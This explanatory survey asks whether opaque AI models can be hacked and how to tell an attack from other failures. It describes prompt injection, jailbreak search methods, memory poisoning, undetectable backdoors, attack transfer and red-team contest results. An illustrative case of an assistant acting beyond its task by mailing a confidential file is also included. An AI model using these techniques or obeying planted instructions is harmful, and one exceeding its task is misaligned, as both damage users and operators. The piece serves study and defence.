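# Can an opaque AI model be hacked, and what counts as evidence that an AI system was compromised

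## What it means for a model to be opaque and for an AI system to be hacked

An AI model is opaque when people cannot see, or cannot understand, how it turns an input into an output. Attackers can hack opaque models, and have done so. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of attacks that work by planting text, lists working exploits that vendors have confirmed, including one that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the user. Showing that an attack caused a particular failure is often much harder, because an AI system can do the same damage through a mistake, bad settings, or a good-faith request from an authorized user.

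The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines hacking as exploiting flaws in computers, networks or programs to get in without permission, interfere with how they run or take information out. It defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. A hacked assistant meets both definitions, so they don't settle whether a given failure was an attack. An attack differs from other failures in its cause, which is seldom clear from the bad output alone.

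### Secret models and unintelligible models

People use the phrase "black box" for two different conditions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes a function too complicated for any human to comprehend from one that its owner keeps proprietary. A model is secret when its developer withholds the code and the weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so that outsiders can only send inputs and receive outputs. If people cannot work out how a model works from its weights, even when all of them are public, the model is unintelligible.

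Rudin's example of a model that is secret but not complex is COMPAS, which US courts have used in parole and bail decisions to score the risk that someone will reoffend. Its owner keeps the formula private, but Rudin cites evidence that it is not complicated, and a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model from China, but nobody can use them to fully explain why the model answers as it does. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and nobody can fully explain those models' answers either.

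A theft or a court order can expose a secret model without making it any easier to understand, and better methods of analysis would make a model more intelligible even if it stayed secret. But owners have a commercial reason to make a proprietary model complicated, because, as Rudin points out, outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 typology, summarised in *Data over dialogue* (2025), adds a third source of opacity, the onlooker's lack of technical training, which an expert witness can remedy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that commentators often overstate technical opacity, since owners can disclose much about even the least intelligible model, and that secrecy can shield decision-makers from scrutiny of their choices. They write about systems that decide matters such as loans and jobs, but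 their argument also applies to hacking. When a company says after an incident that nobody can know why its model acted as it did, the only obstacle may be that the company has not released the logs.

### Weights, context and agents

These models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each weight is the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples to improve the outputs. The model's workings are hard to read largely because no engineer writes the weights by hand.

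In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed, but its context changes from one response to the next. The context is all the text the model receives for a response: system instructions from the operator (the business that deploys the model), the user's messages, retrieved documents, and results from other software. The model reads all this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in that sequence. In his example, a candidate applies to a recruiter who uses an AI system to score CVs. The candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

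An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending email or running code. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that prompt injection is older than agents but more serious with them, because a successful attack can now cause real-world actions.

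Suppose an accounting firm runs an office assistant of this kind. It reads the staff's email, searches the firm's documents, keeps notes from week to week and can send messages. One day it emails a confidential client file to an address nobody in the office recognises.

### Where a compromise can sit

A compromise is a successful attack that changed what a system did, or exposed information it held, against the wishes of the people entitled to decide. At the accounting firm, the compromise could be in the input, the stored memory or documents, the weights and training data, or the computers that host the model.

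Jailbreaks and prompt injections both work through the model's input. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who finds an input that gets the model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) notes that the victim of a jailbreak is often unclear, unlike in an attack where a third party causes a model to write insecure code for an unsuspecting user. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. It is direct when a user types the text to override the operator's instructions, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. In an indirect injection, the attacker is an outsider, and the victim may be a user who only asked for a summary. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that the agent itself fetches the hostile text while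 doing its work.

Jailbreaks and injections overlap, but neither category contains the other. Damianakis and Psounis describe an attacker who forces a support bot to recommend a competitor, which is an injection that breaks only the business's own rules. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model that has no operator instructions is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override. An investigator will normally find a jailbreak in the user's own messages, but after an indirect injection those messages look innocent and the hostile text is in something the model retrieved.

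Memory poisoning means planting text in a store that an AI system consults in later sessions. The attacker is again typically an outsider, and the victim is whoever the system serves afterwards. An email that the office assistant reads in March might leave a false note in its memory that a certain address belongs to the firm's auditors. The assistant could act on that note in May, when the email is gone. Text planted in the shared documents that the assistant searches would work similarly.

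A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model's weights that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker is someone involved in making the model, such as a supplier of training data or training code, and every later customer is a potential victim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that an attacker who plants a backdoor through training data must control both that data and, later, the input that carries the trigger. The firm's assistant could behave normally until the trigger arrives.

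An intruder might also break into the computers that host the model, or steal an employee's password, and send the file without involving the model. NIST leaves such attacks to traditional cybersecurity. An attack through a tool can involve both traditional cybersecurity and the model, because the tool's results go straight into the model's context. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can run malicious code and deliver a prompt injection at the same time.

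### What attackers and investigators can reach

A person's level of access determines which of these places they can examine or exploit. White-box access means having the weights and training data. Grey-box access means having only the logs, prompts and stores around the model, and black-box access means having only inputs and outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines the levels this way for investigators. NIST uses the same terms for attackers, but its grey-box category covers any partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

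The attacker and the investigators in one incident can have different levels of access to the model. An outsider who emails a planted instruction to the accounting firm has barely black-box access, since he may never see the assistant's reply. The firm rents its model, so it has grey-box access when it investigates. The company that supplies the model has white-box access. A regulator who arrives a month later may have only the sent email and the ability to query the current version.

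Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case with three such parties, in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence, while the firm reaches a finding with medium confidence and the regulator with low confidence. Because the case is invented, these confidence levels illustrate the argument but do not test it. Real access is also more uneven than three levels suggest, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or logs without the system instructions.

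### Four claims that need separate evidence

A statement that "the assistant was hacked" can bundle together four claims:

1. The system was open to attack.
2. Someone tried to attack it.
3. The attempt succeeded and caused the outcome.
4. A particular party did it on purpose.

A tester can check whether the office assistant is open to attack by planting a harmless instruction in an email and seeing whether the assistant obeys it. Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. A high rate is not evidence that anyone outside the test has tried to attack the assistant.

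To show that someone tried to hack the system, an investigator has to find the attempt itself, such as a message with hidden text in the firm's mailbox. But an attempt is weak evidence that a hack succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis gathered the entries to two public attack competitions and found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. Contestants send many variants against defended targets, so this figure is not an estimate of the odds for an ordinary mailbox. Still, it shows why the presence of a hostile email in the inbox is not enough to explain the missing file.

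The third claim is that the hidden text caused the assistant to send the file. The assistant may have ignored the text and sent the file for some other reason. One way to check is a removal test, which involves rerunning the incident without one suspected input to see whether the harm disappears. The absence of harm doesn't prove that an agent resisted an attack. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, point to results from WASP, a set of tests for web agents, in which some agents had accepted an instruction they should have ignored but counted as safe only because they lacked the skill to finish the attacker's task.

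Attribution means establishing what caused an incident and, separately, who was responsible and whether they intended it. Even when an injection is proven, there may be no attacker. A client might write "please forward the whole file to our lawyer", expecting a human to read and check the request, but an assistant can act on it just as it would on an attack. When the text is plainly hostile, the attacker may have sent it from someone else's account using a stolen password.

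### Six explanations of the same email

For the accounting firm, an attack is one explanation among at least six.

| Explanation | How it produces the email |
|---|---|
| Attack | A message from outside carried hidden instructions to send the file, and the assistant followed them. |
| Ordinary model error | An employee asked for the file to go to a colleague, and the model filled in a similar-looking outside address. |
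| Misconfiguration | An administrator had entered a former contractor's private address as the project lead's, and the assistant used it. |
| Provider's update | The old model asked for confirmation before mailing outsiders. The provider replaced it overnight, and the new one did not ask. |
| Legitimate request | A partner told the assistant to send the file to an outside lawyer whom the rest of the office had never heard of. |
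| Agent acting beyond its task | An employee asked for a summary of unanswered enquiries, and the assistant went on to answer one by sending the file. |

The recipient, the attachment and the time of sending could be identical in all six. Siu and colleagues tested how general this problem is. One of them went through all 45 attack tasks in WASP and in AgentDojo, another set of tests for agents, and for every task constructed an innocent situation in which a real user would ask for the same action. For example, a user might want someone's passport and bank details sent to an external address because a hired agency is preparing a visa application. Only one person wrote these scenarios, and plausible scenarios are not necessarily likely, so some actions still deserve more suspicion than others. But the exercise supports the narrower conclusion that an investigator cannot tell from the content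 of an action alone whether it was authorised, and also needs to know who asked and what they asked for.

Model error and acting beyond the task are easy to confuse. An assistant that makes an error is pursuing the job it was given but gets a detail wrong, while one that acts beyond the task does something nobody requested, though it may do it competently. Siu and colleagues imagine a support agent that has to find out why one user cannot log in and begins rewriting the password rules for other users in the organisation. Neither case involves an outsider, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun want every investigation to keep open the possibility that a faithfully functioning model caused the harm without any attack.

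An update by the provider can cause an incident and also remove the means of checking what happened. If the provider changes the model without notice after the file has gone out, the firm will be testing a different system from the one that sent it. Even an unchanged model can give different outputs for the same input. For both reasons, one clean rerun does not rule out the assistant as the cause.

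Several of these explanations can be true at once. The hidden instruction might have worked only because an administrator had given the assistant access to the confidential folder, or because last week's update made the model more likely to act on text in emails. In that case, whether the firm suffered an attack or a misconfiguration has no single answer, and it is more useful to establish which of those conditions were necessary for the file to leak.

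## Why attackers do not need to see inside or understand a model

Cryptographers have a long-standing rule that a system's security should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system". Designers who follow the rule assume that the method will leak, so they rely only on the secrecy of a short key that users can replace.

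Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to learned models, because a model has no key. Its weights are the closest equivalent, but replacing leaked weights takes another training run. Each answer a model gives also reveals a little about its weights, whereas a good cipher's output reveals nothing useful about the key. Cryptographers can tie a cipher's strength to a mathematical problem that many people have tried and failed to solve, but nobody has a comparable argument that a language model will refuse a harmful request. For models, developers should therefore treat the principle as planning advice and ask whether a safeguard would hold against someone who knew how it worked. The principle doesn't prove that withholding weights is useless or oblige anyone to publish them.

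It also concerns only secrecy. The designers of a cipher understand their own system, but the owner of an unintelligible model understands it no better than an attacker does.

### Attack as a search

An attacker who wants a particular output can search for an input that produces it. He looks for the input x, within a set A of inputs he is able to send, that maximises S(f(x)), where f is the model and S is his own measure of how close the output he observes comes to what he wants. The set A might contain every image that a person could not tell apart from a given photograph, or every message below a certain length. The search requires him to run f, which anyone with an account can do, but he doesn't have to know what is inside f.

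Suppose a bank flags a payment as suspicious when its score, s = 3a − 2b, is above zero, where a and b are two numbers describing the payment. The attacker doesn't know the formula, but he can submit any a and b and read the score. He starts from the point (1, 1) and raises and lowers each number by 0.1, one at a time.

| a | b | Score returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
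| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Raising a from 0.9 to 1.1 raised the score by 0.6, so the slope for a is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The same change in b lowered the score by 0.4, so the slope for b is −2. The average of either pair of scores is the score at the starting point, which is 1. The attacker can therefore reduce the score by lowering a and raising b. If he changes each by d, the score becomes 1 − 3d − 2d = 1 − 5d, which reaches zero at d = 0.2. A shift of 0.21, which he found with four queries and without seeing the rule, gives a score of −0.05, and the payment goes through.

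Moving both numbers together requires a smaller change to each than moving one, since a alone would have to fall by a third. The more inputs there are, the less each has to change. If 1,000 inputs each had a slope of 1 or −1, a shift of 0.001 in each would be enough to bring a score of 1 down to zero. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, so an attacker can change a classifier's answer with alterations too small for a person to notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers, which are weighted sums like the payment rule, are also vulnerable to them, although people often thought the flaw was specific to deep networks. Making a model easy to understand would therefore not by itself protect it.

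Most models are not linear, so a slope measured at one point is accurate only near that point. The attacker therefore takes a small step, measures again and repeats. Testing every pixel value separately would take hundreds of thousands of queries for each step on an ordinary photograph. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers and describes several ways to avoid this separate testing. Some attackers estimate the slope from random changes to the whole image at once, while others ignore slopes and keep any random change that helps. An attack can work even if the system returns only a label and no score. The attacker starts with an image that already gets the label he wants, then gradually makes it look like the image he is disguising, checking at each step that the label has not changed.

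### Searching over words

Text has no slopes of this kind, because nothing lies a tenth of the way from one word to another. The attacker instead swaps words (or tokens) and keeps the swaps that raise his score. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) adapted an earlier attack that needed a model's weights. In each round, the earlier attack used slopes inside the model to shortlist promising swaps, then ran the model on the shortlist and kept the best. Only the shortlisting needs the weights, so Hayase and colleagues used a freely available model for that step and sent only the shortlisted candidates to the remote model. Another version used random swaps instead of a helper model and took moderately more queries.

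The attackers scored each attempt by the probability that the remote model gave to the exact sentence they wanted it to produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so nobody could try them all. The search is still feasible because each improvement narrows down where to look next.

An attacker who gets only text back can grade the replies himself or have another language model do it, without a theory of why one wording works better than another. This method depends on getting replies, and the outsider who emails the accounting firm's assistant may never get one. Suya and colleagues consider this the hardest position for an attacker, and compare it to writing malware to get past a scanner that the malware's author cannot query. Such an attacker has to prepare his attack on some other system.

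### Transfer and extraction

An attack built on one model often works on another, which researchers call transfer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues altered images almost imperceptibly until one network misclassified them, then tested them on networks with a different number of layers or entirely separate training images. Those networks misclassified many of the images too, though the second model's error rate ranged from 2% to 87% across the pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers they compared.

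An attacker who has no suitable model can train one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) have the remote classifier label a small set of images and train a substitute model on the answers. They then generate new images in the directions where the substitute's output changes most, have the classifier label those too, and retrain. After some rounds, the substitute divides the classes in roughly the same places as the target. Because the attacker has the substitute's weights, he can calculate how small changes to an image affect the substitute's output and use this to build adversarial examples. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84% of the examples made this way.

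The substitute doesn't have to resemble the target internally. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, could serve as a substitute for every type of model studied except decision trees. An attacker can therefore learn how to fool a model they can't understand by studying a simple one.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between models. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the right label, including patterns that people cannot see. Some of these patterns, called "non-robust features", predict well on ordinary images, but a tiny alteration can make them indicate the wrong label. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features, and so to be misled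 by the same alteration.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture so that a standard classifier reported a different class, then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained on them did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the alterations must have contained features that carry real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite a researcher who constructed some that don't use such features.

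*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 language models with public weights. It counted two models as similar if their internal representations placed the same prompts close together. Strong jailbreaks transferred reliably between the most similar models, though they also transferred between some dissimilar ones. The researchers then trained three models to imitate three others' answers to harmless questions. After this training, jailbreaks built on the imitators worked better against the originals. All of these models were open, so applying the result to closed commercial ones is an inference. If it does apply, a developer can't prevent this kind of attack by blocking harmful answers, because attackers can train an imitator on harmless ones.

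Training a substitute is a partial form of model extraction, which means reconstructing a model from its answers. An attacker who guessed that the payment rule was a weighted sum could extract it completely, because the four queries gave him the whole formula. He could not copy a large network by trying every input, since even a 28-by-28 image in pure black and white has about 10²³⁶ possible versions. Papernot and colleagues wanted a substitute that agreed with the target about where one class ends and the next begins, not a faithful copy or even the most accurate substitute. That agreement is all an attacker needs to alter an input so that the target puts it in a different class.

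### Defences that only hid the gradient

Researchers call the full set of slopes at a point the gradient. Standard attacks on image classifiers follow it, so some defenders tried to make it useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences held against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on a hidden or broken gradient. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set on the attacker.

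The attackers used a different workaround for each way of hiding the gradient. Some defences first passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient. Because cleaning barely changed the image, the attackers ran the step as normal but computed the gradient as if the step did nothing. Other defences added randomness, so that each measurement of the gradient gave a different direction, and the attackers averaged many measurements. Where a very long computation made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in other variables. The inputs that fooled the model still existed, and the defences had blocked only one way of finding them. One of the two defences that left the gradient intact trains a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Under attack, this defence remained as robust as its designers had claimed.

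An attacker with a substitute model can avoid the problem of hidden gradients, because the substitute has an ordinary gradient of its own. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. One is that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, which is suspicious because someone with the weights can do everything an outsider can. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the list as a conclusive test, even though some hidden gradients show none of the expected signs.

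The designers had assumed that attackers would have the weights, so these failures provide little evidence about the value of withholding them. They do show that making a model hard to understand may not protect it, because a model can resist one kind of analysis and still be easy to attack in another way.

### Opacity as the defender's problem

An attacker needs one input that works. A defender who wants to certify a model has to rule out bad behaviour on every input, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that in some settings no feasible inspection can do this. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, such as in the last digits of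 the amount requested, and the model will approve it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this model from an honestly trained one. ("Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

The black-box version of the result works for any classifier when the bank can only send inputs and read outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm builds a signature checker into the model and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. To find an input that triggers the override, the bank would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A bank with the weights might still spot the checker,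 because this construction doesn't disguise it.

The white-box version applies even when the bank has the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. In one kind, each unit multiplies the input by a list of random numbers and passes the result through a cosine function. Training adjusts only how much each unit counts towards the decision. The dishonest firm draws the "random" numbers from a distribution that looks normal but has a secret direction built in. Adding the key to an input then shifts every unit's cosine by about half a cycle, plus or minus a whole number of cycles. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every unit's output changes sign, and the decision flips.

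The bank would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to notice that the numbers are rigged. Designers of encryption meant to resist quantum computers also rely on these lattice problems being hard. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature version, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and get the key.

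Later work has made the threat more concrete and shown its limits. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with two ordinary Python libraries, so a saboteur would not need specialist cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, though this is weaker than a proof that no efficient test could find one. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers of the kind people download. Their proof compares the backdoored model with copies of the original that have random noise added to the weights. The backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images by up to 8.5 percentage points.

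*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor in a class of deeper networks that even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have little chance of detecting. The backdoor lets the key holder find very different inputs for which the model gives almost the same output. The paper also reports a weakness in the 2022 cosine backdoor: an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so a firm could hide that backdoor perfectly and still gain no advantage over an ordinary attacker.

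Whether a defender can learn a backdoor's trigger also depends on how the attacker installed the backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned training examples. This attacker relies on training to teach the model the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, can learn it by running the same training. If a trigger is too well disguised to be learned, the attacker can't install it this way. Kaneko assumes that the defender has the weights and a representative set of triggered inputs, but before an incident a defender may have no triggered inputs.

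A defender could also try to disarm a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The method queries the suspect model at many random points and combines the answers, so that a few rigged inputs cannot decide the result. The proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear function, and the work of an office assistant is far more complex.

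*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a defender can detect the input that triggers a backdoor when the model receives it. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Under that condition, an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions, but under certain cryptographic assumptions, none exists for general circuits of moderate size.

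These theorems mean that an investigator can't rule out every backdoor by inspecting a model, even with access to its weights. They are not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor that inspection would miss in a product, and practical searches do find many cruder ones.

### What secrecy is good for

Keeping a model's weights secret still helps protect it. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, including to comply with requests it used to refuse, and the developer can't stop them. Outsiders can't do this if the weights never leave the developer's servers. They also can't compute the model's gradients directly, and have to make up for that with extra queries or a substitute model.

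Hosting the model adds other protections. Every query passes through the developer's computers, where the developer can limit the rate, charge a fee, screen inputs and outputs with separate filters, and ban accounts that appear to be searching for an attack. Suya and colleagues name rate limits, cost and the wish to avoid suspicion as practical constraints on attackers. But these protections come from control of the server, and hiding the weights doesn't guarantee them. For example, if a model ran inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, its weights would be secret, but he could query it as often as he liked.

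OpenAI's changes to its interface made attacks more expensive but did not stop them. Around September 2023, the company stopped reporting the probabilities of words supplied in a prompt, which had given attackers a convenient score. Hayase and colleagues reconstructed the score from other features at a higher cost, but still spent only $80 on an experiment with 574 target sentences. In March 2024, OpenAI changed one of the features they had used. As of that May, attackers could still recover the probabilities, but at significantly greater cost. Attackers can also search for text that gets past a filter, because filters are themselves models. Hayase and colleagues got text past OpenAI's moderation filter nearly every time.

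We can't predict from theory how well a particular product will resist attack. An attacker may know that a search method exists but not how many queries it will take or whether the developer will close his account first. Whether an attack built on one model will work on another is just as uncertain. Hayase and colleagues cite earlier tests in which attack text built on Vicuna, an open model, succeeded 66% of the time against Google's Bard, 46% against GPT-4 and only 2% against Claude. The similarity measure that Angell and colleagues used might help explain such gaps, but computing it requires both models' internal representations, and outsiders don't have those for a secret model.

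## Laboratory attacks on models reachable only through their inputs and outputs

Researchers have measured how often attacks on commercial models succeed, and how much they cost, when the attacker has only black-box access. The results depend on what the model returns, how many attempts the attacker can make and what counts as success.

### From word probabilities to plain text

In their 2024 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Hayase and colleagues used word probabilities to search for inputs that would make the model produce 574 harmful sentences word for word. For 28% of the sentences, repeating the sentence in the input was enough. The search succeeded on 79.6% for at most ten cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. For 39 long sentences on which the search had failed, they doubled the length of the attack text and succeeded on all of them, at an average cost of 41 cents. For comparison,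 they also took inputs found using one open model and tried them on another, without querying the target during the search. Across four pairs of models, this never produced the exact sentence.

*Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers no longer need the probabilities, because they can use the target's ordinary text replies to guide the attack. A program makes a small random change to the input, shows the model the old and new versions, and asks which comes closer to a stated goal. The program keeps the new version if the model picks it, then repeats the process. Asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 100 did not work, because the model tested nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, which hid small improvements. The model was much better at comparing two versions, and when it wrongly preferred the new one, the two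 were nearly equal.

The researchers tested prompt injection on 56 cases in which a document or similar material carried an instruction to misuse a tool, for example to send an email. The search raised the injections' success rate from 23.2% to 75.0% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 26.8% to 62.5% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. For jailbreaks, they used 50 harmful requests and allowed up to 200 queries for each. The success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.5 rose from zero to 100%, with an average of 12.5 queries. On the newer Claude Sonnet 4 it reached only 40%, with an average of 79.3 queries. These jailbreaks started from wording that earlier researchers had tailored to particular models. When the search started from random text instead, the success rate on Sonnet 3.5 was 78%.

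Zhang and colleagues conclude that better calibrated models, whose expressed confidence tracks their real confidence, are easier to attack in this way. Their evidence comes mostly from comparing model sizes. They altered images to fool three versions of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using up to 1,000 queries per image. They succeeded on 5.3% of images with the smallest version, 21.0% with the middle one and 47.4% with the largest. The smallest version always chose the first image, even when the researchers swapped the order, so its answers gave the attacker no guidance.

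The pattern doesn't hold across all the products tested. The same image attack worked on 45.6% of images with Claude Haiku 3.5 but only 14.0% with the larger and newer Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model can also refuse to compare the inputs, as GPT-4o mini did with jailbreaks. The attack therefore needs a model that can compare inputs, but that ability alone doesn't determine how often the attack succeeds.

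### Steering a code assistant

An attacker may want output that looks normal. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024) made code-completion services more likely to suggest insecure code. These services suggest the next lines while a programmer types. The researchers attacked GitHub Copilot and a version of GPT-3.5, and saw only the suggested code.

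Their method adds one short comment to every request, just above the line that the service has to complete. They found the comment by making random changes to candidates and keeping the versions that led to insecure suggestions more often. They ran a separate search for each of 16 known types of security flaw. On GPT-3.5, each search used at most 2.1 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens, which cost $5.80.

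On security-sensitive tasks, the share of insecure suggestions from GPT-3.5 rose from 22% to 73%. Comments developed on two small open models and transferred to GPT-3.5 raised it to 55% and 59%, so an attacker could have achieved most of the effect without querying GPT-3.5 while searching for comments. The code from GPT-3.5 and Copilot passed ordinary functional tests about as often as before, so a programmer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

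An attacker has to control the request to add the comment. Jenko and colleagues built a malicious editor plug-in that did this, but did not deploy it against anyone. An attacker who got such a plug-in installed could already run commands on the programmer's computer before compromising the model.

A single flaw in the finished code is weak evidence of tampering, because an insecure suggestion on these tasks was only about 3.3 times as likely under attack (73%) as without it (22%). Finding the added comment in the logged requests would be much stronger evidence.

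### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks came from gradient-based methods, a language model trained to write better attacks, an evolutionary search, and an online contest with more than 500 people. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

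Two of the defences add text to the context to keep the model on the user's task. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues also tested four detectors that screen text for attacks. The search got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, though it could see each detector's confidence score, which a real service might hide.

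A defence called MELON, which is similar to a removal test, reruns the assistant with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the retrieved text, and MELON raises an alarm. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when they knew its design and wrote injections that told the model to behave differently during the rerun. An investigator who reruns an incident could be misled in the same way if the hostile text's instructions depend on something the rerun changes.

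Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large computing budget because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. The defences may still be useful against ordinary criminals, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks. But a near-zero success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. The automated methods also understated the danger. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them.

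### Public competitions with government institutes

The security firm Gray Swan ran a separate contest with AI companies and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, a contestant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code file. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user.

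Contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or about 3.2% of the total. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For most models, successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, so the contest ended before the attackers ran out of ideas.

To measure how well attacks transfer between models, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. These worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% on a large Qwen model. The 44 attacks that originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most robust model, transferred best, working between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can't query the target would therefore do well to practise on the most robust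 model they can reach. However, contestants could adapt attacks from one model to another during the contest, which may have inflated these rates.

Some attacks needed little adaptation. One contestant wrote a template that presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel. With minimal changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

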